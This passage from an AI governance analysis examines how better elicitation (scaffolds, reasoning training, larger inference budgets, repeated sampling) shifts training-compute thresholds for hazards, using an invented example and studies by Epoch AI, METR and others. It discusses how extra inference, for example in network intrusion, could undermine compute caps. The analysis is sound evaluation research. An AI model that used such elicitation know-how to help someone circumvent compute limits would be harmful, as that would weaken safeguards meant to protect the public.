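The survey is also a poor guide to how much a model released in 2026 will improve, because developers and testers now use many of these methods routinely. Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences was already standard in 2023. If testers let model C write out its reasoning when it first scored 56%, its score already includes the benefit of chain of thought, and a discount for it would count that benefit twice. The discount should cover only methods the first testers did not use.

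### A later estimate for reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which combine extra training with longer thinking. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on.

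On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the gain was about 9. Across three tests and several pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the central estimate was about 10, with a range of 1 to 100.

Users can turn off the longer thinking in the Claude models, which also made it possible to roughly separate its effect from that of the extra training. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3 from each. A tester with an older model and a large inference budget, but no means of training the model, might therefore find only part of the gain.

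Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. Outsiders have to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and few models have both published scores and usable compute estimates. The fitted curve also leaves out improvements in pre-training between successive GPT models, which could understate the gain from reasoning. Reasoning produced essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined.

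With gains ranging from 1 to 100, the corrected threshold in the invented example could be anywhere from 4.6×10^23 to 4.6×10^25 FLOP. A gain of 10 is a tempting discount because it is round and recent, but choosing it does not narrow that range.

### Discounting the invented threshold

The analyst in the example has two measured gains and two possible starting figures: C's 10^26 FLOP and the interpolated 4.6×10^25.

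| Gain used | Starting from 10^26 FLOP | Starting from 4.6×10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1, from retesting A | 2.4×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 |
| 6.8, from retesting B | 1.5×10^25 | 6.8×10^24 |

Three of the four results are certainly too high. B passed in December with 10^25 FLOP, so the hazard requires no more than that. Even after applying a correction, a government that capped training just below 1.5×10^25 FLOP would allow developers to train more models like B.

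The remaining result, 6.8×10^24, is close to the 7.3×10^24 at which the December line reaches 50%. It comes from using the straight line, which removes most of the spacing error, and then applying the discount, which removes the elicitation error. Applying a discount directly to 10^26 leaves the spacing error of 2.2 uncorrected.

An analyst who has no curve to interpolate could use a larger discount to cover both errors, which in the example would be 2.2 × 6.8, or about 15. The analyst should say that the factor covers both, so that nobody later interpolates the threshold and also divides it by 15.

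### Safety buffers at AI companies

Some AI companies write their safety rules to leave room for later improvements in a model's capabilities. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, where a developer takes protective measures at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous. They cite an early Anthropic rule that counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time.

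A buffer on the score and a discount on compute are equivalent when scores rise in a straight line. If the analyst in the example had lowered the danger score by 15 points, from 50% to 35%, the release line would have reached it at 6.8×10^24 FLOP, the same result as dividing by 6.8. Model B was the smallest real model to score above 35% at release, so the analyst would have dated the hazard to 10^25 FLOP from the start.

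Anthropic has also used compute factors in its policy, but mainly to decide when to test. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes testing a new model once it had used 4 times the compute of the last model tested. Anthropic also retested its most capable model every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. The company added that no tester can guarantee they have elicited everything a model can do.

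Later that year, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, because frequent rounds of testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a preliminary check for either of two changes, and a full assessment if one had occurred:

- a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms and expresses both as an equivalent increase in compute;
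- six months' worth of new fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

Anthropic measured the second in calendar time because it had no metric for the size of these improvements. Testers also had to leave headroom for enhancements that might appear in the months after a test. In a footnote, Anthropic described the size of their effects as "very difficult" to estimate.

Neither trigger changes the date of a hazard. If B's developer had followed the six-month rule, it would have retested B and might have found the 53% score, but an analyst would still have had to work out what that score meant for the dated threshold. The factor of 4 determined how far a developer could go before testing again, not how much latent capability a model was estimated to have.

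Anthropic's original 2023 policy came closer to a fixed discount, with a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of capability. The company dropped that number in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations is not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence. This is significant evidence against a precise discount, because Anthropic can retest and fine-tune its own models at will, and a government would usually know less about them.

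Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, no longer contains the fourfold or six-month trigger. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has analysed publicly. For models in internal use, it promises one within 30 days of finding that a model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

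### The case for a single number

A government can apply a fixed discount on the day someone first dates a hazard. In the example, the release scores gave 10^26 FLOP and nobody retested B until December. A tenfold discount at release would have lowered the figure to 10^25, the same figure the retest later gave. If the government had waited for the retest, developers could lawfully have trained and published more models of B's size in the meantime.

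A discount is also easy to check, because anyone who knows the original threshold and the factor can repeat the division without access to secret test questions or a company's models. This matters for hazards such as biological weapons, where publishing the test could help an attacker, and for closed models, which a company can withdraw before outsiders can retest them.

The strongest practical argument for a fixed discount is that countries have to negotiate only one number. Without it, countries that disagree about elicitation would have to agree on a list of models, a set of scaffolds, an inference budget and a method of fitting curves, and each of these choices could favour one country's developers. If one side wants a discount of 5 and the other wants 20, a compromise of 10 leaves each side within a factor of two of what it asked for. Countries can also agree on the number before they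 know which hazard it will apply to, when it is harder to tell who will lose.

A fixed discount can be useful without being accurate, just as a speed limit is useful even though no single speed is right for every car and driver. But speed limits are based on long experience of crashes at different speeds, and nobody has comparable experience of how much hazardous capability people later find in released models. Negotiators who settle on a discount factor of 10 would be choosing a safety margin, and they should describe it as one. They would also need to say how long it should last, since elicitation keeps improving.

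### When a large gain means a small improvement

The main objection to a fixed discount is that the compute-equivalent gain depends on both how much the enhancement helps and how much extra training compute would have helped. If extra compute hardly raises scores on a test, even a slight improvement from the enhancement equates to a very large compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose B takes another test, on which ten times more compute adds 3 points and a new prompt adds 6. The prompt's gain is 10^(6/3), or 100. That is about 15 times the gain of 6.8 from the December methods on the original test, even though those methods added 15 points.

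The figure of 100 is correct for the test that produced it but would be badly wrong for the original hazard. Dividing 4.6×10^25 by 100 gives 4.6×10^23 FLOP. A model trained with that much compute would score about 14% on the release line, so better elicitation would have to add 36 points to make it dangerous. The December methods added 11 points to A and 15 to B.

A flat curve also makes the gain very sensitive to small errors in the estimated slope. On the second test, the gain is 1,000 if ten times more compute adds 2 points, and about 32 if it adds 4. On the original test, the same one-point error in either direction changes B's gain only from 6.8 to 7.6 or 6.2.

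Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, is an example of this problem. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores on a hard mathematics test and estimated that Minerva with majority voting had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 million. They describe some of their estimates as implausibly high. On the easier GSM8K problems, the same methods had a gain of about 6.

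Flat curves may also have inflated the gain for chain of thought. Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, so it was less capable than it should have been for its compute, which made scaling look less useful than it was. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate with models that were probably better trained, and found gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. The gains may also have differed partly because these tests were less mathematical.

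On an eighth test, when neither model used chain of thought, the larger of the two did worse than the smaller one. Chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula produced a gain of 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought was harmful.

For some hazards, the gain is undefined. A language model without tools cannot break into a network because it has no way to send a command. Its score stays at zero however much compute is used to train it, so there is no C′ at which it would match the same model with a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues give no gain for many scaffolds for this reason, and suggest comparing one agent with another instead. An analyst could do this by giving every model a basic set of tools in the first test and measuring later gains from that baseline.

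More generally, Lifland and colleagues regard a very high gain as weak evidence of high performance and substantial evidence that scaling is slowing. They tentatively recommend that future work focus on the scores themselves, especially over long periods.

Before choosing a discount, an analyst should check the scores behind it and reject any gain that comes from a nearly flat curve. The best source would be a controlled experiment on the hazard's own test, using several models that differ only in training compute. Such experiments are possible on a small scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports the gains from several training methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Near the danger score, the same experiment would require several very large training runs. Retesting existing models costs less, but an analyst who has retested enough of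 them to know the gain near the danger score can also read the new threshold directly from their scores.

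## Whether one discount fits every model, task and inference budget

A single discount is exact only if better elicitation is worth the same factor in training compute for every model, task and inference budget. The factor varies even in the invented example, where the December methods were worth a factor of 4.1 for model A and 6.8 for model B. It can vary much more between real models and tasks.

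Most elicitation experiments report gains in percentage points, because outsiders seldom know how much compute went into a model. Some calculations below convert these gains into possible discounts using the slope of the invented release line, 18 points per order of magnitude of compute. The resulting factors only illustrate how far discounts could vary, since the real tests may have steeper or flatter slopes.

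### What the first testers had already tried

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, measured how successive rounds of elicitation affected the scores of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The agents attempted 195 tasks, such as repairing a broken server, writing a small web service and answering hard questions with the help of a browser. They could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and their scores had levelled off by that limit.

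| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | basic: a command line and Python | 5 ± 2% |
| June 2023 release | basic | 30 ± 6% |
| June 2023 release | more tools, and a reward model | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's own improvements, including better prompts, better tools and a reward model, then added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step.

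These results translate very roughly into compute. If GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, then 25 points correspond to a factor of 10, and 8 points to a factor of 10^(8/25), or about 2. An analyst who had dated a hazard with the raw model would have needed a discount of about 20-fold to allow for both steps, while one who started from the June release would have needed about 2-fold, or possibly none.

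METR cautioned that the first gain may be overstated because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It also said the second gain may be too small, since it left obvious techniques untried and used tasks that were not especially dangerous. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once someone has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent.

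Later progress is a reason not to rely on that conclusion. OpenAI announced o1 six months afterwards. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI believes, reasoning training and longer thinking improved a model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned well by a further factor of about 9. METR could hardly have found that gain, because it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which did not offer reinforcement learning. A skilled team's failure to improve a model shows that the methods available at the time can add little more, but it is weak evidence about later methods.

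Using a scaffold also doesn't guarantee good elicitation. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

### Scaffolds that help some models and hurt others

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system that runs the same models with different scaffolds and records both accuracy and cost. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used that system's results for 18 models, mostly to compare a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds designed for a particular test. In some cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost.

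This factor of 100 compares running costs and is not a compute-equivalent gain, so an analyst should not divide a dated threshold by it. It is still relevant to who could afford to use a hazardous capability.

The specialised scaffold's effect on accuracy depended on both the model and the task. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, it made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning, it helped some models and hurt others. A model that beat another with one scaffold had only about a 58% chance of beating it with the other scaffold.

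Gundlach and colleagues used one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline for all their comparisons, and point out that the specialised scaffolds would have shown much larger gains over a baseline without tools. Some of the specialised scaffolds may also work well only on the test they were built for. The data cover too short a period to show whether scaffolds are improving, which is what an analyst would most like to know about latent capability. The leaderboard also had no cybersecurity test when Kapoor and colleagues described it.

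Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled experiment and registered its hypotheses in advance. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times each with three scaffolds. ReAct, the simplest, alternates between reasoning and acting. Another scaffold writes a complete plan before it acts, and the third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater who checks progress. A software fault interrupted many of the Claude runs, so Starace reported the results both with those runs counted as failures and without them. These are the gaps between the best and worst scaffold on the harder questions:

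| Model | Faulty runs counted as failures | Faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

At 18 points per order of magnitude of training compute, a 6-point gap is equivalent to a factor of about 2 in compute, and a 28-point gap to a factor of 36. Changing the scaffold could therefore justify very different discounts for two leading models on the same questions.

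The gaps probably overstate the effect of the scaffolds' structure. ReAct, the worst performer in the 28-point case, had no text editor and a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. Picking the best and worst of three noisy scores also exaggerates the difference. But a determined user could try many more than three scaffolds. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the gaps could differ in ordinary use.

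Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where, excluding faulty runs, the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap.

Other evidence suggests that scaffolds now matter less, at least in programming. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, collected results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed between 33.6% and 53.6% of them, depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. Some narrowing is expected as scores approach 100%, but the odds of success also varied less, by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.3. The comparison is rough because the later range mixes two models and covers fewer scaffolds.

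*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an even smaller effect. Three open models attempted 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds. Differences between the tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in success, differences between the models for 2.7% and differences between the scaffolds for 0.3%. If about half the attempts succeeded, 0.3% means that a scaffold's success rate typically differed from the average by about 3 percentage points. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

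*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. An average score can therefore hide differences that matter for a hazard, since a criminal who wants to break into one particular network can try several scaffolds and needs only one to work.

Gains from other techniques also depend on the task. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let models look up passages from standard pre-training datasets while answering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this raised scores about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute would. They measured the gain directly in compute, so it doesn't need the usual conversion from points. But a factor of 5 from looking up facts is probably more relevant to a hazard that depends on published knowledge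 than to one that depends on a long series of actions.

### How much a larger inference budget adds

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use, and a model that runs out may fail a task it could have finished. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how much this matters. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 up to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, and reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. The combined data cover 12 models and seven benchmarks, with budgets they describe as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults.

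All attempts used one simple scaffold. When a model's working memory filled up, it wrote a summary and continued from there. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the attempts, the scaffold reported to the model whether each answer was correct.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to the largest tested. The last column shows this gain per order of magnitude of budget increase.

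| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench: tasks at a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
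| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models gain little on the two software benchmarks from larger budgets than usual, but for TerminalBench this is partly because the budget rose by less than half. TerminalBench's gain per tenfold increase is close to FrontierMath's, though extrapolating from such a small increase makes that estimate very uncertain. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the token limit. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

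If the invented test responded like FrontierMath, a tenfold larger inference budget would add 11.7 points. At 18 points per order of magnitude of training compute, that is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 4.5. If the test responded like HealthBench, the factor would be about 1.0. A single discount for larger inference budgets could therefore be far too high for one hazard and too low for another.

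Network intrusion seems to be among the tasks that benefit most from a larger token budget. In one of the cybersecurity tests, models attempted 71 tasks that involved breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested were still gaining at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the limit of 50 million. The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, and three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. For the models that were still improving, the score at the largest budget is only a lower limit on what they can do.

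The rules for submitting answers can matter as much as the number of tokens. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely raised the score, but the best of a model's repeated answers beat its first by 14 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was right and 9 when it was not. Such feedback is realistic for a break-in, where the attacker can see whether an attempt worked, but less so for a biological weapon, where someone following a model's instructions may not find out about a mistake for weeks.

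More thinking does not always help. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, a higher setting for reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that a fixed budget may understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones. With large budgets, the newer models solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving. So a discount based on last year's models could be too small for this year's. However, newer models gained less from dividing the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, perhaps because they could make better use of one long attempt.

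The important question for a dated threshold is whether models trained with more compute also gain more. If they do, a discount measured on the largest models will be too big for smaller ones near a cap. The results from McFadyen and colleagues cannot settle this, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides training compute.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

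A more direct approach is to ask how much extra inference compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one. Suppose that saving one order of magnitude of training compute costs α orders of magnitude of inference. A user who multiplies a model's inference budget by M then gets the equivalent of multiplying its training compute by

G = M^(1/α),

until further inference stops helping. If α is 1.5, for example, a hundredfold larger budget is worth a discount of about 22.

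Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's 2023 estimates of how far extra inference compute can replace training compute. Some of the techniques they cover, such as training a smaller model on more data, are irrelevant to latent capability because a developer has to apply them before the model is finished. Repeated sampling, however, works on any existing model. When the answers are hard to check, about 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference can replace at most one order of magnitude of training compute, so the largest discount would be a factor of about 10. When the answers are easy to check, as with a program that must pass automatic tests, 6 orders of magnitude more inference can replace 3 of training, so the largest discount would be a factor of about 1,000.

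A break-in is easy to check, although failed attempts may alert the defenders. The 6 orders of magnitude of extra inference may also be feasible. If model B has 300 billion parameters, it uses about 6×10^11 FLOP per token, so a million attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take 6×10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of B's training compute. A government or a large criminal group could pay for that if one success was valuable enough.

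Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, draws on the same estimates and writes that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, though gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Extra inference helps most when a solution is easy to verify or when people would need a long time to do the task. Extra inference could undermine limits on training compute, because someone who needs only a few very good results could get them from more models.

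*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examined this worry using public test results. It grouped models by training compute and tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

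The token counts do not support the figure of 1.4. Their ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a ratio of 25. The difference matters for a discount because, with a hundredfold larger inference budget, the formula gives about 27 if α is 1.4 and about 53 if it is 1.16.

Neither figure is precise enough to use on its own. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so two models from the groups at 10^24 and 10^25 could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. For the same token counts, α could be between 0.8 and 2.3. The groups also contain different models at different token counts, so the averages do not show what happens when one model gets a larger budget. Some of the models that used many tokens probably had extra training in reasoning. Token counts also measure inference compute imperfectly, because a smaller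 model usually needs fewer operations per token.

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoids several of these problems. OpenAI released both models on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, extra tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as fast as the smaller model's, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. So the discount could rise or fall with model size, depending on the task.

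The same analysis found that the best scores levelled off as token use rose in every period studied, which suggests that a model's training compute still limits what inference can add. Ruiloba Portilla takes this as a reason to keep using training-compute thresholds. But the point at which scores peaked moved towards higher token counts on most of the tests, and the analysis did not cover repeated sampling. Most of its data also came from science and mathematics questions. The curves McFadyen and colleagues measured for network intrusion had mostly not levelled off, so a negotiator shouldn't assume that the plateau on science questions applies to that hazard.

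### What a discount has to specify

A defensible discount has to state which cases it covers. For the invented hazard, it might read: "For network intrusion, if the first testers gave each model a command line and 1 million tokens per task, divide the dated threshold by 3 to 30 to allow for users with 100 million tokens." The numbers are made up, but a real discount would need every part of that sentence.

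The description has to include the domain because extra inference helped much more in mathematics than in medical conversations. It also has to include what the first testers tried because METR's results imply a discount of about 20 for GPT-4 before post-training and about 2 afterwards. The inference budget should cover the number of attempts and any feedback, as well as the tokens. Published sources often omit this information. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 of them for the benchmarks in their main experiment, and 42 did not state a token limit.

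The discount should also be a range, because models differ even when the task and budget are the same. Dividing the interpolated threshold of 4.6×10^25 FLOP by 3 to 30 gives a corrected threshold between 1.5×10^24 and 1.5×10^25 FLOP. If the government aims to prevent the hazard, it should set its cap below the bottom of that range. Quoting only the middle would hide how much the decision depends on the government's tolerance for risk.

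An advocate of a single factor could reply that a rough correction is better than none. Leaving the dated threshold alone amounts to choosing a discount of 1, which assumes that nobody will ever get more out of the models. Suppose the true gain could be anywhere from 2 to 36, the range that Starace's results gave on the invented slope. A discount of 9 would be wrong by a factor of 4.5 at most, whereas leaving the threshold alone could be wrong by a factor of 36.

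This reply is right in most cases, but not all. If error is measured as a ratio, a discount of G brings the threshold closer to the truth only if the true gain is greater than the square root of G. A discount of 10 is therefore an improvement only if the true gain is above about 3.2. If the first testers had already elicited the models' capabilities well and the true gain was only 2, the discounted threshold would be a fifth of the true value, while the original would be twice the true value.

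Even then, a government might prefer the discounted figure, because a cap that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. A rough factor is therefore reasonable until testers have new scores for the older models on the hazard itself.

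## Curves of the best score known at each date

A discount is an estimate of how far a threshold moves when elicitation improves. An analyst who has new scores for older models can skip that estimate and read the threshold from the scores. For each level of training compute, the analyst plots the best score anyone has obtained so far from a model at or below that level. This curve is called the upper envelope, and the threshold is the level of compute at which it reaches the danger score.

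### Reading a threshold from the curve

As before, C_i is the training compute of model i, s_i(t) is its best score recorded by date t, and d is the danger score. The envelope and the threshold are

E(C, t) = the largest s_i(t) among models with C_i ≤ C,

T(t) = the smallest C for which E(C, t) ≥ d.

This gives the same dated threshold as before, because the envelope is a step function that rises only at the training compute of a real model. Plotting the whole envelope also shows how close the smaller models are to the danger score.

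On a fixed test with sound records, the threshold can only fall or stay the same over time, because scores are never removed from the record and so the best known score at any level of compute never drops.

In the invented example, the December 2026 retests raise the steps at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to 31% and 53%, which moves the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The analyst does not have to calculate a compute-equivalent gain, so a nearly flat curve cannot produce an implausibly large correction.

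The lower figure of 7.3×10^24 FLOP comes from drawing a straight line between the December scores of A and B. The line rises 22 points over one order of magnitude of compute, so it gains the 19 points needed to reach 50% at 10^(24 + 19/22) FLOP. This figure estimates the compute a model between A and B would have needed to score 50%. Unlike the staircase threshold, it can rise. If a developer trained a model with 5×10^24 FLOP and it scored only 32%, the line from that model to B would cross 50% at about 9×10^24 FLOP.

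### Two dates for every record

Each score needs two dates, the model's release and the test. Suppose the three models came out in March 2024, May 2025 and June 2026. The record then looks like this:

| Test date | Model | Release date | Score | Threshold after the test (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A | March 2024 | 20% | none yet |
| May 2025 | B | May 2025 | 38% | none yet |
| June 2026 | C | June 2026 | 56% | 10^26 |
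| December 2026 | A | March 2024 | 31% | 10^26 |
| December 2026 | B | May 2025 | 53% | 10^25 |

Most leaderboards and trend charts use only the release date. If such a chart keeps each model's first score, the December gains never appear. If its owner replaces old scores with new ones, B's 53% is plotted at May 2025, and a reader may think people knew of a dangerous model 13 months before C came out. Replacing scores also makes recent progress look slower than it was, because B's score reflects 19 months of improvements in methods and C's reflects none.

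A chart of the record across all models hides the gain in a different way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits growth curves to a "frontier envelope", the highest score so far among 39 models in order of release. In the example, that record would stand at 56% from June onwards, and B's retest would not change it because the chart has no compute axis. Krakauer's curves also show how little one can conclude from a few records. Each is fitted to 7 to 10 points, and the one for a programming test levels off at 104%, above the maximum score of 100%.

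An analyst can separate latent capability from better recipes by tracking both when models were released and when their scores were recorded. Let E(C, r, t) be the best score at compute C recorded by date t among models released by date r. Holding r at June 2026 and moving t to December lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and all of that fall is due to latent capability. Moving r to December as well adds model D, which scored 60% with 10^25 FLOP and a better recipe. The staircase threshold stays at 10^25, but the threshold found by drawing a line between models falls from 7.3×10^24 without D to about 4.5×10^24 on the line from A to D. This further fall is due to D's recipe.

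### Old models that nobody retests

The envelope counts only the scores that testers have obtained. If nobody had retested B, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 however good the December methods were. Missing retests therefore leave the threshold too high, which makes a cap look safer than it is.

Retests of old models are uncommon even at organisations that specialise in testing. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a measurement may come some time after a model's release and that METR skips some releases. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, it redid only 14 of its 33 model estimates. Some of the other models were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold.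 METR left out others because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to affect its trend.

METR's last reason makes sense for a trend in the best models but not for a dated threshold, because a small model far from the frontier may set the threshold.

Many models also lack a usable compute figure. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public records for 62 AI systems. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no estimate of training compute. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems had both figures, so a plot of time horizon against training compute from these records would have seven points.

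### Leaked answers and faulty tests

When test questions and answers appear online, developers may include them in later training data, deliberately or not. A small new model that has memorised the answers can then set a false record and make the threshold too low. This is a good reason to base a retest on old models, whose original training data cannot include answers that leaked after their release. The answers can still reach an old model through fine-tuning data or web search, and a scaffold's designer may have adjusted the scaffold until it did well on the public questions.

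Secret tasks are the obvious remedy, but a secret test can still measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI developers, testers and users. In the simulation, switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between test scores and user satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few.

Tests also contain mistakes. Epoch AI reports error rates of 43% and 40% in the two parts of the first version of its FrontierMath test. In its revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. METR (2026) later corrected a mistake in its statistical model as well, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

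A score that is too high stays in an upper envelope until someone finds the mistake, whereas one that is too low is replaced as soon as someone gets a better score. The threshold should rise when testers remove an invalid record.

Changing the test also removes the guarantee that the threshold never rises. When METR revised its tasks, the measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although neither had become less capable, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Keeping the higher of the old and new figures would mix two tests, so an analyst should instead start a new envelope whenever the tasks change.

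### How repeated attempts raise the record

The highest of many noisy scores tends to rise with the number of scores, even if nothing improves. Dave and colleagues built this effect into their simulation, where in each round a developer publishes the higher of its previous score and a new noisy measurement.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, give the average of the highest of n independent draws, in standard deviations above the mean, as

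n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The formula adds up every possible value x of the highest draw, weighted by the chance that one draw lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it. The average is 1.54 for 10 draws, according to the table in *Expected values of normal order statistics*, and about 2.5 for 100. For 1,000 draws, Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, calculates 3.24, with a 95% range of 2.68 to 4.05.

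The table applies these averages to the invented test, assuming it has 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. The last column converts the false gain into training compute along the release line.

| Independent scores | Average height of the best one | False gain on the test | Equivalent factor in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 8 points | 2.7 |
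| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations | 13 points | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations | 16 points | 8 |

Suppose B's true ability had stayed at 38%, and 100 teams had each tested it once on a fresh set of 100 questions. The highest of their scores would have been about 50% on average. The envelope would have put B at the danger score even though neither the model nor the methods had improved.

The effect is smaller when the attempts share their errors. If teams use the same 100 questions and those questions happen to suit B, all the teams benefit, so only the variation between runs differs from team to team. Something similar happens when developers try many versions of a model before publishing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and found in a simulation that privately testing 20 versions raised the best score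 by about 50 points. Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related versions are.

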